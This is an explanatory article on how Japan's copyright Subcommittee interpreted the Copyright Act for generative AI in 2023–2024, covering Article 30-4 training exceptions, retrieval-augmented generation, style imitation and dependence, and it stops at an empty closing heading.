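# Japan's Legal System Subcommittee on AI and Copyright: The Deliberations of 2023–2024

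## The Subcommittee, its members and the law it had to interpret

The Legal System Subcommittee is a panel of legal experts that advises the Japanese government on copyright law. It met seven times between 26 July 2023 and 29 February 2024 to work out how the existing Copyright Act applies to generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on a user's instructions. On 15 March 2024 it issued its conclusions in *AI to chosakuken ni kansuru kangaekata ni tsuite* (2024), called the General Understanding on AI and Copyright in English. The document does not change any statute or bind the courts.

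### Place in government

The Agency for Cultural Affairs (Bunkachō, here "the Agency") administers the Copyright Act and takes advice from the Council for Cultural Affairs. The Council was established on 6 January 2001 under the act that set up the education ministry, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Council for Cultural Affairs*. It studies questions referred by the education minister or the Agency's commissioner and gives them its opinion. Separate subdivisions deal with the Japanese language, cultural properties and copyright. The Copyright Subdivision hands topics to smaller groups. According to an organisation chart in the education ministry's *Council for Cultural Affairs* (2022), the Legal System Subcommittee considers the shape of the copyright system, while two sister groups handle basic policy and international rule-making.

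The Agency's Copyright Division served as the Subcommittee's secretariat and prepared its drafts. It also reported on the Subcommittee's work to others in government, including on 11 December 2023 with *State of Discussion in the Legal System Subcommittee* (2023), a set of slides listing the open issues. Results pass from the Subcommittee to the Copyright Subdivision and then to the full Council. *On Setting Up Subcommittees* (2012), the Subdivision's decision about an earlier legal subcommittee, has the Subdivision's chair choose the members and allows findings to be released only after the Subdivision has considered them. SOFTIC, a Japanese software information centre, recorded that the Agency reported the General Understanding to the Subdivision on 19 March 2024 and to the Council on 27 March.

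### Why it took up AI

By 2023 generative AI had reached the general public, and creators were complaining. Keiko Momii, then head of the Copyright Division, summarised their objections in a talk that October. *Recent Trends in Copyright Policy* (Momii, 2023) lists the fear that AI will learn from works people laboured over and then mass-produce similar ones, the training of models on pirated copies, and the lack of payment from commercial developers. Creators also objected to additional training, in which someone trains a finished model further, often on a small set of works, to imitate one artist's style. Some who did not use AI worried that people would accuse them of using it. Momii also recorded favourable opinions, such as the view that the tools could ease labour shortages.

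Developers and users were also worried, mainly about infringing copyright unintentionally. The Subcommittee collected the concerns of all these groups in one chapter of the General Understanding. It warned that copyright law could not resolve all of them, because the law protects an author's expression but leaves others free to use the same style.

The request for legal work came from the centre of government. On 26 May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts, published a paper on the issues AI raised. The council warned that infringements might become so numerous that rights holders could no longer resolve their disputes. It advised the government to first explain the existing law carefully, and then determine with experts when AI output counts as a copyrighted work, when using that output infringes copyright, and when training unreasonably harms rights holders. The G7 leaders'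 summit in Hiroshima that same month led to the Hiroshima AI Process, whose agenda included intellectual property.

The Intellectual Property Strategic Program, which the government's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters adopted on 9 June 2023, turned this into a task list. The Cabinet Office's *Generative AI and Copyright* sets out its three copyright questions:

- When does training on copyrighted works "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner, in the words of the proviso to Article 30-4?
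- How much must a user contribute creatively for AI output to count as a copyrighted work?
- When does the use of AI output infringe, if the output resembles a work in the training data?

Under the Program, officials were to consider both the progress of AI and the protection of creators. On 30 June the Copyright Subdivision decided to assign the subject to the Subcommittee, according to Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, and the Subcommittee began less than four weeks later. By October its agenda also included when training has the kind of purpose Article 30-4 requires, a question that was not among those three and later proved important.

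Both government papers gave priority to clarifying current law and left further measures for later study. The Subcommittee also limited itself to clarifying current law. It treated AI as a tool that people use and are responsible for, and it tried not to read the Act in any way that contradicted the rules for people who create without AI.

### The thirteen members

| Profession | Members |
|---|---|
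| Scholars (8) | Tsukasa Aso (Kyushu), Shigeki Chaen (Osaka), Yuriko Haga (Seikei), Tetsuya Imamura (Meiji), Ryo Shimanami (Kobe), Taro Suizu (Tokyo), Tatsuhiro Ueno (Waseda), Etsuko Yoshida (Osaka Institute of Technology) |
| Practising lawyers (4) | Kensaku Fukui, Tatsuya Nakagawa, Masashi Sawada, Yumiko Waseda |
| Judge (1) | Hiromitsu Magira (intellectual property division, Tokyo District Court) |

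Chaen became chair at the first meeting. The selection was the meeting's first item and the only one that the published agendas mark as closed to the public.

The Subcommittee's members were law scholars, lawyers and one judge, according to the roster in the General Understanding. The Agency's English overview, quoted in *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024) by the Australian body Copyright Agency, describes them as "law scholars, lawyers, judges and other experts", which is right in substance but slightly too broad. No artist, publisher, collecting society or AI company had a seat, though creators and AI firms appeared as witnesses.

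This was a choice, since other Japanese bodies did include interested parties. The Cabinet Office ran a parallel study group on intellectual property in the age of AI, also with thirteen members. Its membership list includes the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, a vice-president of the AI developer Preferred Networks and the president of Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists. Ueno and Fukui sat on both bodies. The study group had a different job from the Subcommittee. According to a Cabinet Office planning note, *On Holding the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era*, it would follow the legal analysis under way at the Agency and take up wider matters, such as returns to creators, technical remedies and the patenting of inventions made with AI. The Subcommittee's own parent, the Copyright Subdivision, also included rights holders. The education ministry's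 *Assignment of Members to the Subdivisions* (2022) lists a composer who was a director of JASRAC, the main Japanese music royalty society.

The people who settled the wording were lawyers by training or trade, and the affected industries could make their case to them only through testimony, written comments and the parent body. The members also had views of their own. Ueno, for example, had argued since 2016 that Japan should exploit its unusually broad exception for machine analysis, and had called the country a "paradise for machine learning". His *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* is the fullest account in English by a participant.

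### Article 30-4

Under the Copyright Act, the copyright owner controls certain acts, including reproducing a work, transmitting it to the public and transferring copies. Anyone may read or remember a work without permission. Training a model would also need no permission if it involved no copying, but loading works into a computer normally reproduces them. Ueno explains that this can infringe copyright even if the copies never leave the company. Japan has no general defence like American "fair use", under which a court weighs the fairness of each unauthorised use. A developer without a licence therefore needs a specific exception, and licensing every work is not feasible when datasets can contain billions of items.

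Japan's parliament first passed such an exception in 2009. The provision, then Article 47-7, allowed reproduction for information analysis, meaning the extraction and statistical study of elements from a large body of works or data. Ueno considers it the world's first exception of its kind, five years before the United Kingdom's.

The present rule comes from a wider reform. In April 2017 the Copyright Subdivision considered whether Japan should adopt something like fair use, and decided against it. It preferred several provisions of differing flexibility, and sorted uses of works into three "layers" according to the harm they could do to the owner:

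- **Layer 1:** uses that fall outside the normal purpose of a work and ordinarily do the owner no harm, such as processing in the background of a computer system. For these the Subdivision wanted a highly flexible rule, and Article 30-4 is one result.
- **Layer 2:** uses that also fall outside the normal purpose but may do slight harm, such as showing a fragment of a work in search results. These got a somewhat tighter rule, Article 47-5.
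- **Layer 3:** uses that may compete with the work in its market but serve a public purpose, such as quotation, education and news reporting. Here parliament was to draw the limits case by case.

Parliament passed the amendment on 18 May 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. The Subcommittee pointed out that programs able to generate content already existed during the reform, and that the government's 2016 intellectual property programme had mentioned them. These programs became widely used only later.

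The central test in Article 30-4 is the user's purpose. A person may use a work without consent if the purpose is not to enjoy, or let others enjoy, "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work". Enjoyment here means the intellectual or emotional satisfaction that people get from reading, watching or listening. The rationale is that copyright owners earn their money from people who want that satisfaction, so a use that does not aim at it takes no customers away from them. For example, a company that repeatedly photographs a painting to test a new camera is not using the painting for enjoyment. The company's own account of its purpose is not decisive, because the manner of the use and the events leading up to it also count.

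The Article then lists typical cases, including information analysis, which covers AI training. Because the Article allows use "in any way", it covers more than copying, and a developer may also pass a training dataset on to others or put it online. Ueno adds that the exception applies to both commercial and non-commercial users, does not require lawful access to the works, and does not let copyright owners opt out.

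The permission covers only use that the purpose requires, though the Subcommittee did not think that volume alone exceeds this limit, given how much data machine learning needs. The permission also does not apply if any purpose of the use is to let people enjoy what the works express, even if the main purpose is analysis. One of the Subcommittee's main disputes was over how to tell when a developer of generative AI has such a second purpose.

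The closing clause, called the proviso, withdraws the permission where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", which depends on the kind of work, its purpose and how the user exploits it. Before 2023, the Agency had one standard example, in which a publisher sells a database built for information analysis and a firm copies it to train a model instead of paying for it. Whether the proviso reached much beyond that example was one of three open questions that the Program wanted clarified.

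### Article 47-5

When people see part of a work, Article 30-4 may no longer apply, but Article 47-5 sometimes does. It covers services that search for information or analyse data by computer and supply the results. Such a service may show a small part of a work alongside its results and make the copies it needs in preparation. A plagiarism checker, for example, stores a large number of articles, compares a student's essay with them, and displays the sentences that match. The Article allows this even though readers may well enjoy those sentences, because the display is minor and incidental to the result. Whether a display is minor depends partly on the proportion of the work shown, the amount shown and the precision of the display. The provision matters for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches a body of documents and writes its answer from what it finds.

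### Similarity and dependence

Both Articles concern the use of existing works as material. When someone claims that a model's output infringes copyright, Japanese courts apply a two-part test that the Supreme Court set out in 1978 in a case about the song *One Rainy Night in Tokyo*. The later work infringes only if it is similar to the earlier one and depends on it.

Similarity means shared original expression. In a 2001 judgment, the Supreme Court considered whether one can directly perceive the essential features of the old work's expression in the new work. A picture of a harbour may be similar in this sense if it repeats the particular arrangement of figures and boats in one of a well-known painter's canvases, but not if it shares only the painter's style, such as the brushwork and colours.

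Dependence means that the maker drew on the earlier work. Two songwriters who independently write the same melody do not infringe each other's rights, however close the match. Courts infer dependence from circumstances, such as whether the defendant had a chance to hear the song and how close the resemblance is. Generative AI makes this inference harder. A user who feeds an existing picture into an image generator and asks for a variation plainly depends on it. But if a picture was in the training data, another user may get a near-copy of it without ever having seen it, a situation that did not arise in the older cases.

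The outcome also affects what the owner can claim. A court can order an infringer to stop even if the infringer was not at fault, but damages require intent or negligence, and criminal punishment requires intent.

### Why the result could not bind anyone

The Subcommittee explained that copyright law governs rights and duties between private parties. A ministry that enforces a regulation can announce the standard it will apply, but a court decides whether a company has infringed an illustrator's copyright, based on the facts of the case. This was true even though a serving judge sat on the panel.

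Courts had issued hardly any judgments on generative AI, and the ordinary course would have been to wait for more. *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, by the Japan Copyright Office (the English name of the Agency's Copyright Division), describes the Subcommittee's work as an attempt to answer public concern without waiting for precedents to accumulate. Tamura (2025), in *Copyright Law Issues Surrounding Generative AI*, still knew of no reported Japanese case on whether AI output can be a copyrighted work. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) likewise found no judgment recognising copyright in such output, although investigators had by then treated it as protectable in a criminal inquiry.

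Meiji University's *Opinion on the Draft General Understanding* (2024) questioned whether the Subcommittee should fill the gap. It accepted that sorting out the issues was useful, but argued that flexible provisions such as Article 30-4 need courts to give them meaning by deciding real disputes. It said the draft went too far into hypothetical cases on which interpretations differ widely, and should stress that it was not an officially approved interpretation. The concern is fair, because a cautious company may follow a government panel's interpretation even if it isn't binding, and the disputes that would have tested that interpretation then never reach a court.

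The final text partly addresses the objection. The Subcommittee presented it as its view at the time of publication, subject to revision, and as a reference for developers, users and rights holders assessing their legal risks. It declined to judge any existing AI system. It used footnotes to record disagreement on several points, and Tosaki and colleagues caution that the document often sets out several views of an issue without recommending one.

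## Hearings and the list of questions, July to November 2023

The Subcommittee used its first four meetings to hear what people feared from generative AI and to decide which legal questions those fears raised. It met on 26 July, 5 September, 16 October and 20 November 2023, according to the meeting list at the end of the General Understanding. Witnesses appeared in September and October, and in November the Agency presented an outline made up largely of questions.

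### July and September

After choosing its chair on 26 July, the Subcommittee went over that year's copyright amendments and then turned to AI. Inoue (2024) records in *Agency For Cultural Affairs, Subcommittee On Legal System Of The Copyright Subcommittee* that the discussion started from a paper sorting the issues. A diagram from that meeting, which the Subcommittee later adapted for the General Understanding, marks the points where a developer might copy works, which are collecting and processing data, first training the model, and training it further. Each copy needs its own legal justification, so a company might be entitled to copy a billion web pages to build a model but still infringe by copying thirty drawings by one illustrator to train it further.

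On 5 September the Subcommittee heard its first expert witnesses. It also had a paper collecting the opinions of creators and copyright owners, and most of the complaints that Momii summarised the following month came from it. Creators complained that judges already required a close match before finding two works similar, which they said was too strict for AI output. The Subcommittee could not easily satisfy them, because loosening the test only for AI output would conflict with its aim of treating work made with and without AI consistently, and loosening it for everyone would expose human artists to more claims from one another.

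All three questions in the government's intellectual property programme were still open after these two meetings, as the list in National Law Review's *Japanese Government Identified Issues Related to AI and Copyrights* (2023) shows. The Agency generally regarded feeding works to an AI as information analysis but had not settled the exceptions.

### The hearing of 16 October

The official list dates the third meeting to Monday 16 October. Asia News Network's *Newspaper association urges copyright law revision regarding AI* (2023), a report from the *Yomiuri Shimbun* published that Wednesday, also places the hearing on Monday. SOFTIC gives the date as 15 October, a Sunday.

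The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association asked for an early revision of the law that would let copyright owners forbid training or require developers to seek their permission. It described a search engine with generative AI that used news articles, including some meant only for subscribers, to answer questions. According to the association, a large part of the answers came from articles the AI had learned without permission, and some of the wording was close to the originals. It feared that such output would damage news organisations' business. It also argued that training on articles already fell under the proviso to Article 30-4, because newspapers sell collections of article data for information analysis.

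The search engine illustrated the loss of readers better than it illustrated harm from training, because such a service may rely on retrieval-augmented generation, which a ban on training would not necessarily stop. In its November outline, the Agency treated retrieval separately and asked whether Article 30-4 could apply to it at all. The argument about article data concerned training more directly, and the Subcommittee returned to it when it discussed databases in the new year.

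The manga artist Takahiro Ozawa, by contrast, told the Subcommittee that generative AI would bring manga production more benefits than drawbacks, and that its spread could make Japanese manga culture more diverse. His evidence made it harder to treat creators as a single group opposed to AI, but as one artist's view, it did not refute the complaints collected in September.

The third witness was Kentaro Torisawa of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research body that develops AI. Torisawa explained that a language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next, and does not normally paste together pieces of its training data. The Subcommittee used this explanation in the General Understanding, where it also acknowledged that the mechanism worried many people and urged developers to explain it better. Some models can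 reproduce what they were trained on, however, and several of the later questions were about such models.

Torisawa also described how large language models might help people check a text for copyright infringement, and the obstacles to using them this way. According to Asia News Network, the NICT researchers said they would pursue research to help prevent infringement. Such a tool could alert users to a resemblance to a work they had never seen, but it could not determine whether the shared material was protected expression or only an idea.

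Inoue notes that members also received a survey of how other countries were responding. The Subcommittee later cited this survey when it committed to monitoring the American lawsuits over fair use and the European Union's rules on data mining and AI.

### Evidence from outside the meetings

The Agency also gathered views outside the Subcommittee's meetings. Momii told the Cabinet Office's parallel study group on 11 December that the Agency had interviewed people individually and taken account of opinions given to the study group, according to the minutes. Several companies and rights holders spoke to the study group, so their views reached the Subcommittee at most indirectly. On 18 October the study group heard JASRAC, the Japan Intellectual Property Association and the image-generation company AI Picasso. On 7 November it heard Microsoft Japan, which asked for its slides to be kept confidential,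 and the newspaper association again. The association's description of its article databases prompted the study group's secretariat to ask whether unfair competition law might protect them. Such protection would not depend on Article 30-4.

On 11 December, after the outline had appeared, Akihiro Hino, chief executive of the game company Level-5 and a creator of the *Professor Layton* and *Yo-kai Watch* series, gave the study group the fullest argument that the law should restrict training as little as possible. He doubted that an AI could invent a good new character without learning from Doraemon or Pikachu, much as human artists learn from their predecessors. He said people should check the finished product for infringement, as they would if an employee had drawn it. He also warned that if the law kept the best works out of training data, someone would train on them illegally and end up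 with the most powerful AI.

Hino owns characters that others might want to copy, so he too would bear some of the risk. But his company used AI mostly to suggest layouts and ideas, which its staff then redrew. A freelance illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is in a weaker position, and Hino's proposal to check output would not help if the output imitated only the illustrator's style.

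### The outline of 20 November

The fourth meeting had a single item of business, AI and copyright, and the Agency brought a ten-page outline of the future General Understanding. The outline, which the Agency also gave to the study group in December, sorts the complaints by who made them:

| Group | Main complaints |
|---|---|
| Creators and performers | Developers train on works without permission, including pirated copies; AI may produce infringing copies in bulk; imitations of style or voice may take creators' work; a flood of AI output may leave less room for new creation |
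| AI developers and service providers | They may become liable for infringement that nobody intended, or that a malicious user brought about |
| Users of AI | They may infringe unknowingly; others may attack them even when they have not infringed; fellow creators may look down on them for making no effort; their output may have no copyright protection |

Under each complaint, the Agency wrote the legal questions that the complaint raised, with references to a longer list at the end. That list has 28 entries, one of them a repeat. Eleven concern training, ten concern output, three concern the copyright status of output, and four concern other matters. The list puts training first, whereas Momii's October talk had started with infringement by output.

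The Agency changed the complaint about imitation and lost work more than any other when it drew up the list. It split the complaint into two questions, whether copyright in existing works extends to output that shares only their style, and whether creators suffer a harm the Copyright Act recognises when lawful AI output fills the market. The second question then became whether a copyright owner could invoke the proviso on the ground that non-infringing output was reducing the market for their works. This covered only part of what creators feared, because the proviso protects the owner of a work that someone has copied, and an illustrator who loses a commission loses payment for a drawing that does not yet exist.

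The Agency described style and voice as things copyright does not cover, and warned that the list of questions included issues copyright law alone could not resolve. The Subcommittee kept that warning in the final text.

The companies' fear of malicious users was easier to turn into a legal question, namely who counts as the infringer when a user obtains an infringing picture from a company's service. The Agency proposed considering how often the system produces infringing output, what the user typed to get it, and whether the company had taken technical steps to prevent it, especially if the company knew of the danger. The question mattered as much to rights holders as to companies, because both the newspaper association's search engine example and an illustrator's complaint about a copied drawing could raise it.

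Some users faced online abuse although they had infringed nothing, and the only relevant question the Agency could raise was when AI output infringes copyright. A clear answer might help these users defend themselves, but it would give people who dislike AI art on principle no reason to stop. In response to the worry that output might lack copyright protection, the Agency asked more practical questions about how detailed a user's instructions must be and whether repeated attempts, choosing among several results or retouching the result should count toward protection.

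Some of the Agency's questions suggested an answer. For instance, it asked whether it was right to think that a copyright owner could not normally have a trained model destroyed. Its questions about pirated copies and the harm done by lawful output were open. Momii told the study group that members gave a range of opinions at the meeting, and the Agency began revising the text. The list of complaints hardly changed afterwards, although the Subcommittee added one basic question on behalf of companies about whether AI training infringes copyright at all.

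### Should developers pay for training?

A compensation scheme written into the Copyright Act was one possible answer to creators' complaint that developers trained AI on their work without paying. Developers would pay a levy under a general rule, and copyright owners would receive money without negotiating each use.

The Agency raised the idea of a levy in the outline but suggested that it would be hard to justify theoretically within copyright law. Its reason was that Article 30-4 rests on the theory that analysing a work does not harm the interests copyright protects. If training does no such harm, there is nothing for a levy to compensate.

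Momii explained that another of the 2023 amendments, which the Subcommittee had gone over at its first meeting, lets people use certain works for up to three years when they cannot establish whether the owner would agree, provided they pay compensation. This payment takes the place of a licence fee, since the use would otherwise infringe. By contrast, a developer who meets the conditions of Article 30-4 needs no licence.

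The reasoning is consistent, but it depends on the theory of harm behind the 2018 amendment, which creators were disputing. Elsewhere in the same outline, the Agency left open whether large volumes of lawful AI output could unreasonably prejudice copyright owners. If they could, the premise that training does owners no harm would fail in those cases. The argument also concerns only what copyright theory can justify. Parliament could still make developers pay for another reason, such as keeping creative work financially viable.

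Not all creators wanted a levy either. The Cabinet Office had received more than 1,100 public opinions on AI and intellectual property, and the December minutes summarise those on returning revenue to creators. Some respondents favoured the idea, but others objected that a right to compensation in exchange for unlicensed training would take away creators' power to refuse. Some thought the discussion premature while people were still distributing models trained on a particular illustrator's drawings without permission, and one respondent said their drawings could not be converted into money. One of the objections from the opposite side was that developers train on almost everything online, so the people owed payment are close to being society as a whole, and the best way to repay them is to let everyone use the results.

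In its final text of March 2024, the Subcommittee kept the Agency's reasoning, except that it added "normally" to the outline's statement that training for information analysis does not harm the interests copyright protects. This leaves room for cases in which Article 30-4 does not apply. In those cases, a developer needs permission unless another exception applies, and the copyright owner can ask for a fee in return.

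The outline had also suggested looking at payment outside the framework of copyright law, to support a healthy cycle of creation. The final text called for studying how to encourage payment through the market, using technology and a clearer understanding of the issues. The study group had already confirmed that a valid contract to share revenue remains effective even where an exception allows free use. A newspaper could therefore sell a developer convenient access to its archive, but an illustrator whose drawings are freely available online would have much less to sell.

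## The first drafts and the disputes over purpose, style and dependence, December 2023 to January 2024

The Agency took a month to draft answers to the outline's questions. It published a first draft at the fifth meeting, on 20 December 2023, according to HARAKENZO's *Agency for Cultural Affairs releases "Draft Approach to AI and Copyright"* (2024), a notice from a patent and trademark firm. A revised version followed on 27 December, and members had until 4 January, over the New Year holiday, to comment in writing. They discussed the text again at the sixth meeting, on 15 January. Ueno records that a second revision was also dated 15 January and that members had 16 and 17 January to respond. Public consultation began on 23 January.

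A dispute about databases also started on 20 December and lasted until the end of the process. The other main disagreements concerned the purpose of training, the imitation of an artist's style, and dependence. The Subcommittee recorded minority opinions without saying who held them. Ueno names some of the people involved, but he argued for one side in several of these disputes.

### Training with more than one purpose

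The Subcommittee read Article 30-4 as covering AI training only if the developer has no enjoyment purpose at all. For example, someone who copies an illustrator's drawings to train a model may also want the model to reproduce parts of those drawings for people to look at, in which case the Article would not cover the copying.

To rule out the exception, the enjoyment must concern the works that the developer copies. A developer does not lose the exception merely by looking forward to enjoying the new pictures a model will make, because those pictures are not in the training set.

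One example of mixed purposes in the Agency's slides of 11 December, which set out the questions from the November outline, was additional training meant to output the training data "as is". By March, the example had become additional training by someone who intends the model to output "all or part of the original expression" in the works. The Subcommittee illustrated this with deliberate overfitting, which means training a model so closely on its examples that it reproduces them. An undated summary sheet, *Key Points of the Approach to AI and Copyright*, refers to outputting the original expression "as is", which may have been an intermediate wording.

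A developer could have argued that the words "as is" covered only a complete copy. The final wording also covers a developer who aims to reproduce a recognisable figure from a drawing against a new background. The change narrowed the example in one respect, because the final wording covers only original expression and not the facts and ideas in training data, which anyone may reuse.

The Agency's slides had a second example, additional training for output "strongly influenced" by the training data. The Subcommittee made this example conditional, so that strong influence alone is not enough to lose the exception. A developer who trains on a small set of works without intending to reproduce their expression loses the exception only if, on the facts, the aim was still to produce output in which people can directly perceive that expression.

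### One added word

Developers rarely say they want to reproduce other people's work, so a court would have to infer their purpose from circumstances. The Subcommittee held that the purpose at the time of training is decisive, but that later output can be evidence of it. A few outputs that match training works do not ordinarily prove an enjoyment purpose, but it was unclear how many would start to count as evidence of one.

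Under the draft of 20 December, frequent matches could help to show such a purpose. Ueno objected in a written comment on 2 January that companies might feel forced to prevent frequent matches to rely on Article 30-4 at all. The word "remarkably" was then added before "frequently".

The difference matters because, if a court infers an enjoyment purpose, the developer needed permission for the training copies it made months or years earlier, unless another exception applied. A company training on billions of images cannot know precisely how often its model will produce a match. Under the lower threshold, a cautious company might have treated output filters as a condition of lawful training, although Article 30-4 contains no such condition.

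Copyright owners have reason to dislike the change. They cannot observe a developer's intentions, and output is often the only evidence they can collect themselves. The Subcommittee did not quantify "remarkably", and even remarkably frequent matches are only one factor. Matches do not count against the developer if they result from users deliberately asking for copies. Filters can still help a developer, because a footnote records one opinion that effective measures against infringing output could help show that the training had no enjoyment purpose.

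### Is information analysis always outside enjoyment?

Some lawyers rejected the idea of mixed purposes. The copyright scholar Yasuyuki Echi argued that any use for information analysis is a non-enjoyment use, because the Article lists analysis as an example of one. According to Ueno, Makiko Takabe took the same position at the Copyright Subdivision's meeting on 19 March 2024, after the Subcommittee had finished its text.

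On their reading, a developer who deliberately overfits a model could still rely on Article 30-4 unless the proviso applied. If it did not, the copyright owner would have to wait for infringing output before objecting. On the Subcommittee's reading, the owner can object to the training itself. The owner may also have a better chance of getting the model destroyed. The Subcommittee considered destruction unavailable in ordinary cases, but thought courts might often treat a model trained with such a purpose as the product of an infringement.

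Ueno also cites Echi for a broad reading of the proviso, under which training on one creator's works could be unlawful because it harms the future market for those works. Echi would therefore accept more training under the purpose test than others would, but also rule out more of it under the proviso.

Ueno defended the Subcommittee's reading by pointing to Article 47-5, which also deals with information analysis but sets tighter limits. He therefore found it understandable that the Subcommittee would apply only that Article when a developer plans to output the works it analyses. If Article 30-4 already covered all copying for analysis, Article 47-5's separate permission for preparatory copies would be much less necessary.

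This supports the Subcommittee's reading but does not prove it, because two exceptions can overlap, and a service would still need Article 47-5 for the display itself, whichever Article covered the preparation. Echi and Takabe's argument follows more directly from the wording of the list, while the Subcommittee's approach better fits the Article's rationale that a use should not take away customers who would pay to enjoy the work.

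### Retrieval-augmented generation

The same distinction determines how the law treats retrieval-augmented generation. To build such a system, a company typically copies documents into a database of vectors, which are lists of numbers that let a computer find passages related to a question. The company might therefore copy a newspaper's articles even if it never trains a model on them.

The Subcommittee thought Article 30-4 could cover this copying if the company does not aim to output the articles' original expression. For example, a service that reads an article about a bridge closure and answers only that the bridge will reopen on Monday has passed on a fact. If the company builds the database so that answers will repeat the reporter's sentences, Article 30-4 does not apply, and the company must rely on Article 47-5 instead.

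Article 47-5 can cover both preparing the database and quoting a short passage in the answer. A service normally needs a licence if it reproduces more than a minor part of an article, or if its main purpose is to supply the articles' expression. Ueno compares retrieval to a medical service that analyses past cases, recommends a treatment and shows extracts from the information behind its recommendation. He expects the scope of Article 47-5 to become a major issue in Japan.

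Under the Subcommittee's approach, the newspaper association, which had complained about AI search in October, has an argument against answers that reproduce substantial passages. Newspapers have little basis for objecting to an answer that conveys the news in different words, even if the reader then has no reason to open the article.

Article 47-5 is harder to rely on for image generation. The Subcommittee considered that if a generator places expression from an existing picture inside a new one, the use of the existing picture is inseparable from the result and therefore not incidental to it.

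### Imitated style

The dispute over style concerned models further trained on a single creator's works. Ueno's examples are Studio Ghibli's films and the Beatles' music. Suppose a company further trains an image generator on sixty drawings by one illustrator and offers it online. Customers make a hundred thousand pictures in her style, and magazines stop commissioning her, but none of the pictures repeats original expression from her drawings.

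She cannot sue over the pictures, because they share only her style. No one on the Subcommittee disputed this, but members disagreed about whether the company was allowed to copy the sixty drawings.

The purpose test might already settle the matter. The Subcommittee observed that a small group of works by one creator may share original expression as well as a style. A set of drawings in which the same distinctive figure often appears may be an example. A company that trains the model to reproduce that expression has an enjoyment purpose and loses the exception. The Subcommittee repeated this point in its discussion of the proviso, which suggests that it wanted readers to check for shared expression before dismissing a complaint as one about style.

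If the drawings share only a style, or the company aims to reproduce only that style, the illustrator must rely on the proviso about unreasonable prejudice to the copyright owner. The Subcommittee's general test is whether a use conflicts with the market for the work or obstructs its potential future sales.

The majority accepted that AI output could take demand away from a particular creator, but did not consider this a relevant harm if the output shared no original expression with the training works. The proviso refers to the copied work, and the owner of copyright in that work has no control over pictures that merely resemble it in style. Copyright leaves ideas free because, if one artist could own a style, other artists would lose some of their freedom of expression and the public would get fewer works.

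The minority argued that the "interests of the copyright owner" in the proviso may differ from the losses caused by infringement, so the illustrator's lost commissions could count even though no customer infringes her copyright. Ueno cites Echi and another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, for the related argument that training focused on one creator's works could damage the future market for those works.

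The argument for separating the proviso from infringement has some merit. If the proviso applied only when a model produced infringing output, it would add little in these cases, since the owner can already challenge that output, and training intended to produce it already fails the purpose test. But the proviso also applies elsewhere, for example to protect the sale of databases made for analysis. The minority's argument also fits lost sales of the existing drawings better than lost commissions for new ones.

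Ueno raised three objections to the minority view:

- Copyright does not protect a creator's interest in being the only source of a style, so losing that position can hardly be an "unreasonable" prejudice to a copyright owner.
- Article 30-4 undisputedly allows reverse engineering, in which a programmer analyses existing software to learn how it works. A competitor may use unprotected algorithms found this way to write a rival program and take customers from the original. Ueno doubted that the proviso should apply there.
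- A broad proviso could discourage companies from developing specialised models that are meant to produce a lot of output.

The first objection partly assumes its conclusion, because the minority claimed that the proviso protects interests beyond those protected by infringement law. The comparison with reverse engineering is harder to answer, since it involves the same exception and a similar loss of customers. An illustrator could reply that a rival programmer still has to write a new program, whereas a trained model can replace her at almost no cost per picture. That difference affects the size of the loss more than its legal character. The third objection is a prediction about developers, and it has to be weighed against the risk that creators might stop publishing their work if such models spread.

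The members argued over this passage at the sixth meeting and again at the seventh, on 29 February, where Ueno spoke against the minority view. They kept both positions, with the majority's first, followed by a sentence recording "a certain number" of opinions that the proviso could apply when AI output displaces demand. Elsewhere the Subcommittee put dissent in footnotes. According to Ueno, this is the only place where it recorded a minority opinion on such an issue in the main text and described its support in this way.

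The wording helps the illustrator somewhat, because her lawyer can show a court that some government advisers supported the argument. A company planning such a model also cannot treat the point as settled. But the illustrator still has to persuade a court to prefer the minority view.

The Subcommittee also mentioned claims outside copyright, for instance against someone who intentionally or negligently harms another person's business or personal interests by generating pictures. Such a claim may be difficult because the Supreme Court held in 2011, in the North Korea case, that using a work the Copyright Act doesn't protect is normally not a civil wrong unless it harms a different legally protected interest. One opinion in a footnote suggested another possible route, that courts should consider how easy it is to create with AI when they decide which features of a work are protected expression.

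### Dependence on works the user has never seen

The Subcommittee had to decide whether a person who used an image generator could rely on the defence of independent creation if the output was a near-copy of a drawing that the person had never seen but that had been used to train the model.

An earlier government committee had discussed this problem in a March 2017 report, which Ueno summarises. Some argued that if the use of AI always ruled out dependence, people could avoid liability by copying through an AI or falsely claiming to have used one. Others replied that a model may retain only abstract fragments of a work, in which case it uses ideas rather than expression. They also feared that treating any access to a work as dependence would eliminate the defence of independent creation. Koji Okumura, who edited a book on AI and copyright with Ueno, proposed finding dependence if the trained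 model retains a work's expression, but not if it retains only ideas.

That test is difficult to apply to a model whose knowledge is spread across billions of numbers. The Subcommittee used a simpler starting point based on what the user knew and what the training data contained:

| Situation | Dependence |
|---|---|
| The user knew the work, for example because they uploaded it or typed its title | Yes |
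| The user did not know the work, but it was in the training data | Normally presumed |
| The user did not know the work, and it was not in the training data | No; the resemblance is a coincidence |

The café owner has no access to the drawing herself, but the model provides it. The Subcommittee therefore presumed dependence, except where a system is technically prevented from outputting the original expression of the works it was trained on. A filter might block such output, or the developer might be able to explain from the system's design why it will not occur. The user would have to present these facts, and a court could then find no dependence.

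The exception is odd because the question arises only after the system has produced something similar to a training work, and that similarity is itself evidence that the safeguard failed. Ueno says the circumstances in which a court could deny dependence need further study.

One opinion in a footnote rejected the exception. On that view, a model that has learned from a work depends on it even if the company adds filters, and the filters can only show that the user was not negligent. The illustrator could then make the café owner stop using the picture but could not claim damages. The Subcommittee added that she might still recover a reasonable licence fee, on the principle that the café owner should not keep a benefit gained at her expense.

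The café owner will also struggle to prove what was in the training data, which only the developer knows. The Subcommittee noted that a court can sometimes require the developer to disclose it. The illustrator may not need that evidence, because a court can infer dependence from a very close resemblance alone.

### Provider liability and the status of output

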